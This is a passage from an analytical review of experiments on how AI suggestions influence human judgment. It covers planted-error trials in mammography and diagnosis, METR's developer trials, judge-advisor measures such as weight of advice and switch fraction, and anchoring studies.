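Another difficulty is that people may refuse to work without AI. In early 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which experienced software developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly assigned to do each one with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it said the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because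 a growing number of developers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI.

Among the developers who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the trial are those for which developers expected AI to help most.

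The effect of dropping out depends on when it happens. If developers decline to join, or withhold a task before tasks are randomly assigned, the two conditions remain comparable, and the trial gives a fair answer about a narrower group of people and tasks. If developers abandon a task after being assigned to do it without AI, this biases the comparison, because the remaining unassisted tasks are no longer a random sample. METR also saw this when one developer finished none of their unassisted tasks, but judged it a less serious problem than refusals to join or submit tasks.

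METR measured time, but the same selection would distort a study of judgment. Raters who refuse to work without AI plausibly rely on it most, so a trial without them would understate how often raters defer. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept the unassisted condition. Another option is to give everyone a fixed set of tasks, as trials with written medical cases already do, so that participants can't choose which ones to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the selection of tasks, but METR expects it to increase refusals and make effects harder to detect. METR also plans to make more use of surveys and records of developers' ordinary work, which don't require an unassisted group but lack the protection of random assignment.

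## Experiments that show raters wrong suggestions on purpose

An AI's own mistakes are a poor test of its influence on people, because they tend to fall on items that people also find hard, as they did in the simulated consultations of Cusacovich and colleagues. Experimenters can avoid this problem with *planted errors*, wrong suggestions that they put into the AI's output without telling raters which ones they are. If they randomly assign some raters to see the right suggestion for an item and others to see a wrong one, the item's difficulty can't explain a difference between the two groups' verdicts.

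### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

For a single item, the *causal pull* toward answer a is

P(H1 = a | a suggested) − P(H1 = a | b suggested),

where H1 is the assisted judgment and b is some other answer. Suppose 80% of radiologists call a mammogram benign when the AI suggests "benign", and 30% do so when it suggests "malignant". The pull toward "benign" is 50 points. Both groups see the same image, so apart from chance only the suggestion can account for the gap. Verdicts with causal independence have a pull of zero on every item.

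The worked example shows why the wrong suggestions should fall on items at random. Let r be the share of right suggestions that a rater accepts, and w the share of wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers, a rater who rejects a wrong suggestion gives the right answer. The rater is therefore right with probability r after a right suggestion and 1 − w after a wrong one, and the pull toward the right answer is

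r − (1 − w) = r + w − 1.

The unassisted raters in the example gave the AI's answer on 75% of the items it got right and 50% of the items it got wrong. Their pull under the formula would be 25 points, although they never saw the AI's answers, only because the AI's mistakes fell on harder items. These raters are right on 70% of all items. If an experimenter had chosen at random which items got wrong suggestions, the raters would have matched 70% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, so their pull would be zero.

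A strong pull isn't bad in itself, since a right suggestion ought to change some minds. The difference r − w shows how well raters tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In the worked example, the echo has a pull of 90 points and a difference of zero, while the discriminating rater has a pull of 30 points and a difference of 50. An experiment that reports both r and w can therefore test for both the AI's influence and added information.

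Adding a group that sees no suggestion lets researchers separate how much right suggestions help raters from how much wrong ones hurt them. If raters are right on 70% of items alone, 90% after a right suggestion and 60% after a wrong one, the 30-point gap between right and wrong suggestions consists of a 20-point gain and a 10-point loss, and only the loss is over-reliance. Many experiments leave this group out, so their results combine the two effects.

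### Experience and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

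| Radiologists | Right grade after a right suggestion | Right grade after a wrong suggestion | Fall | Highest possible share of wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points | 54.5% |

The last column follows from the third. A reader who accepts a wrong suggestion must give a wrong grade, but a reader can also give a wrong grade that differs from the suggestion, so the share of wrong grades is an upper limit on how often readers accepted wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers accepted 79.7% of right suggestions and may have accepted up to 80.2% of wrong ones, so their results are compatible with echo. Very experienced readers accepted wrong suggestions at least 28 percentage points less often than right ones, but they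 were still wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

When the system suggested a grade that was too high, inexperienced readers also followed it significantly more than the other two groups did. In screening, such an error can lead to a biopsy for a healthy woman.

The fall of 60 points overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The right and wrong suggestions appeared on different mammograms, so any difference in difficulty between them would increase or reduce the fall. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the team also acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. If inexperienced readers would have been right on 60% of the mammograms without AI, for example, a third of the fall would come from losing the help of a right suggestion.

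The 2026 eye-tracking study *Augmentation or erosion?* made the missing comparison by having ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors. Where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' eyes also settled less often and for less time on these cases.

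*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested the usual remedies, explanations and warnings, with 92 radiologists. Each graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, and eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. In one study, some radiologists saw only the suggestion, others could also open a heat map of the supposedly suspicious areas, and a third group could open the map and a list of case attributes. In the other study, radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, while a comparison group watched no video. The grades followed both right and wrong suggestions in every condition, and neither the explanations nor the videos weakened this effect much.

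Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, came closer to the ideal design by making two versions of every case. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote text reports for 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, and two radiologists checked the reports and decided the correct answers. One version of each case had a suitable estimate of the cancer risk, and the other had a false estimate, 33 to 80 percentage points away, with a matching interpretation. Twenty radiology residents each received one of two survey forms at random. Each form included every case once, with the suitable estimate where the other form had the false one.

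The residents gave each case a BI-RADS category and chose a plan: biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up or annual screening. Half the residents were in their first three years of training, and the other half were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Residents | Answer | Correct with a suitable estimate | Correct with a false estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
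| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Plan | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced | Plan | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Because both versions describe the same patients, the gap between the last two columns measures the pull toward the correct answer. For plans, the gap was 32 points among early-stage residents and about one point among advanced ones. In the malignant cases, early-stage residents chose the right plan 92% of the time when given a suitable estimate and 48% of the time when given a falsely reassuring one.

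The false estimates affected early-stage residents' plans more than their categories (32 points versus 19). Dusunceli Atman and colleagues take this as a sign that trainees who identify a finding correctly may still let the AI change their plan. Some residents may have done this, but the totals don't prove it, because the study scored the two answers separately. In malignant cases with suitable estimates, early-stage residents chose the right plan 92% of the time but the right category only 44%. They therefore often chose the right plan with a wrong category, and changes to those plans would also lower the plan score. Either way, recording only the category would have missed much of the AI's effect on patients.

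The advanced residents' resistance to false estimates may have little to do with how they regard AI. They knew more about breast imaging, as the categories they chose when given suitable estimates show, so they could use their own knowledge to reject a false one. They also noticed that something was wrong, rating their trust in suitable estimates at a median of 5 on a scale of 1 to 5 and in false ones at 1. Early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. The experiment had ten people in each group and used text-only cases, so it supports a conclusion about trainees with and without relevant knowledge more than one about practising radiologists.

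### Advice that physicians can ignore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They could use their usual resources and, like ordinary chatbot users, decided for themselves when to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

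Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

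These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect performance on those cases, the entire loss came from the other three and was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points on a case with a planted error. This estimate is rough, but it shows how much an overall average can understate the effect of a wrong recommendation.

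The trial compares bad advice with good advice and has no group working without AI, so part of the loss may again come from the absence of good advice rather than from being misled. It also can't show whether the course helped, because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it. The result shows only that the training did not remove the effect.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial of a remedy. All 72 physicians, again trained in the use of AI, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The ratings averaged the opinions of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group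 that saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Two kinds of behaviour could explain the result, which the trial's summary presents as a way to preserve clinical judgment. A red light may have made physicians reread the case and find the mistake themselves. Or they may have dropped the recommendation because they trusted the light, which would mean they had switched from following one AI to following three others. Researchers could distinguish the two by sometimes showing a red light beside a sound recommendation and counting how many physicians abandoned it.

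Whether advice comes from a machine or a person may make little difference to how much it sways people. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both conditions. A hospital that replaced its AI with a colleague's opinion might therefore have a similar problem if physicians saw that opinion before forming their own.

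### Noticing an error without changing the score

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured separately whether experts noticed planted errors and whether they acted on them. The EduPanel system uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing EduPanel's output. They then saw its score and reasons for each of the 120 video-criterion pairs, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its output, but did not mention planted errors.

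The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points, but later discarded eight of these, including errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. They compared the remaining 26 planted errors with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the right answer. The experts' average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the unaltered scores. These ratings gave an AUC of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error receives a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen unaltered score. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the experts could not tell them apart.

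Raters can have an AUC of 0.77 and still miss most errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores, a ratio of 4.4. Their assent was much weaker evidence, since they let 90% of correct scores and 56% of planted errors pass, a ratio of 1.6. In the terms of Goldman's argument, the second factor in the odds is above 1, so the experts were not merely echoing the scores they were shown, but someone relying on their assent alone would learn little from it.

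The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of their 312 ratings on planted errors and 17% of their 960 ratings on correct scores. The paper reports a "misdirection rate" of 17%, meaning revisions that moved toward the planted score and away from the right answer, and a rate of 16% for constructive revisions on correct scores. These rates have different denominators. The 17% is a share of only the revised ratings, so about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors, or under 4%, moved the wrong way. The 16% is a share of all 960 ratings on correct scores. As shares of all ratings in each group, constructive revisions after a correct score were more than four times as common as misdirected revisions after a planted one. However, the experts had committed to a score before seeing EduPanel's, which probably made them harder to move.

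One researcher decided the correct answers after reading the experts' blind scores, their discussion and EduPanel's own comments. This favours EduPanel, whose average error was 0.55 points against these answers and 0.85 against a consensus of the blind scores. When Dong and colleagues replaced the researcher's answers with four references built from the blind scores, the detection AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78, but the benefit of assistance on unaltered items shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

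The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing EduPanel's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on the unaltered items. Dong and colleagues count this as independent evidence that EduPanel helps experts judge more consistently, because alpha does not depend on which answers are treated as right. But if twelve people each move partway toward the same number, they will agree more whether or not the number is right.

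### The order of a list as a suggestion

A computer can suggest an answer through the order in which it lists the options. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database and lists similar prints, most similar first. A human examiner then decides whether any of them matches. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim gave 23 examiners thousands of these lists as part of their normal casework, which few studies of AI assistance have done. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers moved up or down. The prints stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts came from the order.

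The experiment used 3,680 lists of 15 prints each. The position of the true match affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong person from a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) adds that the examiners spent more time on the print that the computer appeared to rank as most similar.

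Starting at the top of the list is sensible, because in ordinary searches most true matches come first. But the habit makes an examiner's choice of the first candidate weaker confirmation of the computer's ranking than it appears. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police force that already keeps the candidate prints from examiners until they have finished analysing the mark from the crime scene, and is considering removing the similarity score and shuffling the list. An examiner who chose the computer's top-ranked candidate from a shuffled list would not have known its rank.

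### How planted errors differ from natural ones

In most of these experiments, people rather than an AI produced the wrong suggestions. The mammography system that Dratsch and colleagues presented did not exist, and a senior radiologist drew the heat maps that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used. Such experiments measure how people respond to a system's reputation, which the experimenters can set as they like. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports an extreme case, in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others 95%, but it was right half the time in both conditions. That is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so anyone who followed the algorithm was responding only to its reputation.

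The experiments also contain far more errors than most real tools make. The share of wrong suggestions was 30% in the main set of Dratsch and colleagues, and half in the breast-imaging study and in the flawed set of the physicians' trial. In EduPanel, the researchers altered 28% of the scores, whereas the unaltered ones were off by two points or more in only 6 of 86 cases. The overall cost of wrong suggestions depends heavily on this share. Write e for the share of suggestions that are wrong. Then

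overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy after a right suggestion + e × accuracy after a wrong suggestion.

For the inexperienced radiologists, this gives an accuracy of 62% when 30% of suggestions are wrong and 78% when 3% are. The calculation assumes that people respond to suggestions in the same way however rare errors are, which is doubtful. Radiologists who almost never see a mistake may check less, so their accuracy after a wrong suggestion could be even lower than in the experiment.

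An experiment with a realistic error rate may include too few wrong suggestions to measure how people respond to them. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed participants the true output of a highly accurate system. Only 10% of the pairs of photographs showed different people. Participants who saw only the system's verdict, without a similarity score, became more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. But the system made no mistakes on the test, so the experiment could not measure how participants would respond to a wrong verdict. Even at an error rate of 3%, a session of 40 items would contain only about one error on average.

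Planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors a model makes on its own. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven language models 158 hospital records of patients with rare blood diseases. The models tended to do better on the records where the physicians' own initial diagnoses had been better, with a correlation of 0.57 for whether a model's ten suggestions included the right disease. Models' own errors are therefore more common in the cases where physicians are least able to notice them, whereas errors planted in randomly chosen cases will often be in ones where the physician knows the answer.

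Screening can make planted errors even easier to catch. Dong and colleagues removed errors that an expert would need outside knowledge to recognise, but reviewers miss some real mistakes because they lack that knowledge. In a video about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. EduPanel noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. These experts would probably also have missed a mistake of this kind made by EduPanel.

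Catch rates also depend on the size of the error. EduPanel's experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A researcher can therefore raise or lower the catch rate by choosing the size of the errors, so the rate means little without a description of them. Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, because a specialist who invents a wrong recommendation can give it a convincing rationale without the contradictions a real model might leave in.

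Raters who spot two absurd suggestions may also start to distrust all the others and accept fewer of them, right or wrong. This would make the AI's influence look weaker than it is in ordinary use. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried to prevent this distrust by keeping errors to 27% of suggestions and making six of the eight errors only one grade off. In the physicians' trial, where half of the flawed set was wrong, part of the 14-point loss could come from physicians who rejected good recommendations after noticing a bad one.

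Researchers can check whether planted errors make raters suspicious by comparing how often raters accept correct suggestions before and after their first planted error. For this to work, the items must appear in a different order for different raters. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed all 92 radiologists the same sequence, so a drop in acceptance toward the end could reflect either growing distrust or harder mammograms. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues randomised the order, which would allow the comparison, though only a rough one with 15 cases per resident.

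## Experiments in which raters judge first and then see the AI

Experiments with planted errors measure how far an AI's suggestions move a group of raters, but they don't show which raters changed their minds or on which items. To find that out, researchers can ask each person to rate an item blind, show them the AI's answer, and ask again. Psychologists call this the *judge-advisor design* and have long used it to study how people take advice from one another. The judge is the person who has to decide, and the advisor is any person or program that offers an opinion.

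### Measuring movement toward the AI

For numerical estimates, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a teacher gives an essay 60 marks out of 100, sees that a grading program gave it 75, and settles on 70. The weight is 10/15, or 0.67. It would be 0 if the teacher had stayed at 60 and 1 if the teacher had moved to 75.

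If the first estimate equals the AI's, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, small revisions can produce extreme weights. A teacher who gives 74, sees 75, and settles on 78 after rereading the essay has a weight of 4. A group in which half the teachers ignore the program and half copy it has the same average weight, 0.5, as a group in which everyone moves halfway. Because the formula doesn't include the ground truth, it can't show whether moving made the mark more accurate.

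When answers are categories, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", researchers can count changes instead. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use the *switch fraction*:

switch fraction = items on which the person switches to the AI's answer / items on which the first answer differed from the AI's.

In the worked example with 100 items, the unassisted rater and the AI gave different answers to 30. The AI was right on 20 of these and the rater on 10. If the rater then sees the AI's answers and switches to them on 18 of the 30 items, the switch fraction is 60%. This fraction doesn't show how many of the 18 switches were on items the AI got right.

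Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore split the disagreements by who was right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which in words are

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice,

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice.

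The table compares two raters who start from the worked example's unassisted answers and each switch their answers on 18 items, on the assumption that neither changes an answer that already matches the AI's.

| Rater | Switches when the AI is right (20 items) | Switches when the AI is wrong (10 items) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 82% |
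| Indiscriminate | 12 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 76% |

When there are only two possible answers, a rater who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong has two scores that add up to 1. A sum above 1, like the selective rater's 1.45, means that the rater had some idea of when to switch. The indiscriminate rater's final verdicts still add information, but all of it comes from the blind ratings. This rater gives the AI's answer on 90% of the items the AI got right and 80% of the items it got wrong. If the rater switched on every disagreement, both figures would be 100% and the final verdicts would add no information.

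Researchers need to report both scores because the same change to the AI's output can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9 points compared with feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval). They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6 points compared with no explanation (95% interval). Both effects could be small, since the intervals come close to zero, but they suggest that examples made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

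Both scores leave out every item on which the rater's first answer matched the AI's. In a table comparing measures of reliance, Raees and Papangelis mark the scores as not applicable to these items. Such items make up 70 of the 100 in the worked example, including ten that the rater and the AI both got wrong. The scores would be the same whether the AI made the rater surer of one of those ten mistakes or reasoned so poorly that the rater noticed the mistake and corrected it.

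Few items may remain. In the example, relative self-reliance is calculated from only ten, and that number falls as the AI improves. The items also differ from person to person because they depend on each person's first answers. A skilled rater's wrong first answers tend to be on hard items, where even good advice may be difficult to recognise. Comparing a skilled group with an unskilled one therefore means comparing results on different items.

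Training can cause the same problem within a group. He and colleagues had 249 people answer logical-reasoning questions with an AI's advice, and found that people who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that explained people's mistakes led these participants to rely on the AI more appropriately, but may have had the opposite effect on people who underestimated themselves. He and colleagues also expected the tutorial to make people better at the questions. If it did, it would have changed which first answers were wrong as well as how people responded to advice.

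### How far a person should move

To decide whether someone moved too far, researchers need to know how far the evidence justified moving. For two numerical estimates, this is a short calculation. Let the first estimate be H0 = Y + e and the AI's estimate be A = Y + f, where Y is the truth and the errors e and f average zero. Let the errors have spreads (standard deviations) s and t, and a correlation of ρ. A person who puts weight w on the AI gives the final estimate (1 − w)H0 + wA, and its error has the variance

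(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)ρst.

Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

best w = (s² − ρst) / (s² + t² − 2ρst).

Suppose the teacher's marks have an error spread of 10 and the program's have a spread of 5. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the program is 100/125, or 0.8. The teacher who gave 60 and saw 75 should therefore settle on 72. Marks combined this way have an error spread of about 4.5, slightly smaller than the program's alone.

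If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the teacher and the program both give too much credit to long essays, the best weight on the program's mark is (100 − 25)/(125 − 50) = 1. The teacher should then adopt the program's 75, because averaging in the first mark would not make the result more accurate. If the correlation is above 0.5, the best weight is above 1. The teacher then tends to make larger versions of the program's errors, so the best estimate lies past the program's mark, in the direction away from the teacher's.

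A high weight of advice therefore doesn't prove bias. The teacher who settled on 70, with a weight of 0.67, moved too little in both cases. If the errors are independent, a teacher who gives the program a weight of only 0.3 has an error spread of about 7.2, which is worse than copying the program's grade.

To make this comparison, researchers need the ground truth for enough items to estimate both spreads and the correlation. The formula also gives one weight for all items, but a teacher who knows which essays are hard to mark should follow the program closely on those and hardly at all on the others. Two teachers could therefore have the same average weight even though one used the program far better.

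### Anchoring or sensible updating

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel carried no information, so any shift toward it was a mistake. An AI's answer does carry information, so it is harder to tell whether a shift toward it is a mistake.

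Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, define anchoring on an AI as giving its output too much weight in Bayes' rule. Their model multiplies three ratios, each raised to a power:

odds of an answer = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

A perfectly rational person has α = β = γ = 1, and an anchored person has β above 1. For example, if an AI is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, its answer should multiply the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7. Somebody with β = 2 would multiply them by 32 and override the AI only with very strong evidence against it. Since a higher β makes agreement more likely, Rastogi and colleagues use the rate of agreement with the AI to measure anchoring. They didn't collect a first answer on the test items, so we can't calculate how far participants moved toward the AI.

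In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples on which it had that accuracy. In the 36 test items, they reversed eight correct predictions, which left the AI right 58.3% of the time. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each item, and they rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time helps people adjust away from the AI's answer.

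Their second experiment, with 479 participants, included a group without AI. The researchers withheld three important facts about each student from the AI, so that people would have information it lacked. The AI was right on 60% of the items and unassisted people on 61.9%. On the items where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, 61.8% of unassisted answers were right, compared with 36% to 38% in three of the assisted groups. The figure was 43.8% in a fourth group, which saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low and had more time when it was low. The assisted groups therefore over-relied on the AI in the strict sense, but their overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9%, almost the same as for people working alone.

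Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that these participants acted sensibly on the information they had. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and their training confirmed it. On the figures from the first experiment, even a participant who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have let the AI's answer multiply the odds by 5.7, when its real accuracy on the test justified only 1.4. Collins adds that the only way to avoid losing accuracy when the AI is wrong is to ignore it, and the assisted groups did much better than unassisted people when it was right. He also notes that groups who followed fewer wrong predictions tended to follow fewer right ones.

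Disagreement rates can't settle the matter, because they don't show how strong a participant's own evidence was. Collins notes that a participant may have started from the AI's answer and adjusted, or may have deferred to it unless something looked clearly wrong. The effect of time is ambiguous for the same reason. Someone who studies a student's record longer has more evidence, so even a person with β = 1 would reject more wrong predictions after 25 seconds than after 10.

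Rastogi and colleagues defend the false accuracy figure as realistic because a model's accuracy often falls on data unlike its training data. That is a fair reason to study the situation, but it attributes the effect to the accuracy claim and doesn't show that people give too much weight to claims they have reason to believe.

Collins thinks people more often give an AI too little weight. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which participants who chose to use a forecasting model could alter its forecasts. Those who could change ten forecasts made them less accurate on average, and those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points did about as well as the unaltered model. These results are a good argument for following the model more closely if the goal is accurate forecasts. But a rater who reasonably trusts a false accuracy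 figure is no better as a check on the AI than an anchored rater, because both pass along the AI's errors.

### Committing to an answer first

People might resist an AI's influence better if they had to decide before seeing its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. In the study, 199 Mechanical Turk workers saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and another group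 worked without AI.

Together, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but participants still followed wrong suggestions on some items that they would have answered better alone. This result combines the three designs, so it doesn't show how much a first decision contributed. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an employer who adopted such a design might mainly help the raters who needed it least.

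In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before the output appeared and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and showed a red flag beside any that scored 60% or more. Ground truth came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

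| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist marks a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right, on clear-cut findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong, on clear-cut findings | 62% | 66% |

The agreement figures in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the AI flagged only 11% of the findings. A radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. The second row is more informative, though its six-point difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen.

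The last two rows cover the types of finding on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, where the ground truth is most reliable. Each finding is either present or absent, so a radiologist who was wrong when the AI was wrong gave the AI's answer. Radiologists who saw the AI at once accepted 96% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones, a difference of 58 points. Those who answered first accepted 94% and 34%, a difference of 60 points. Answering first made radiologists follow the AI slightly less, but it hardly changed how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

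The flags provide a better test of anchoring than agreement does. The radiologists could see the confidence score, so a red flag beside a score of 61% gave them almost no additional evidence. If they marked findings much more often just above the 60% threshold than just below it, that would suggest the flag itself influenced them. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the threshold among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and 11 points among those who answered first.

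Most of the 11-point jump must already have been present in the blind answers, because the radiologists who answered first added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the flags, about 4% of the flagged findings they assessed. The findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see, or the statistical model may have fitted them badly. The 13-point difference between the two groups is therefore a safer estimate of the flags' influence than the full 24 points, although it comes from only 19 people. It is still better evidence of anchoring than a high rate of agreement, because a sensible reader had little reason to respond to the flag.

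The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, and their switch fraction was about 5%. An organisation that wants a second opinion would get one this way, but it would gain almost nothing from showing the radiologists the AI's output.

That could still be a good arrangement if somebody followed up the disagreements. However, the radiologists who answered first were less likely than those who saw the AI's output immediately to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful. Answering first didn't noticeably lengthen the task (the median was 152 seconds per X-ray, compared with 139), but the times varied too much to rule out a real difference.

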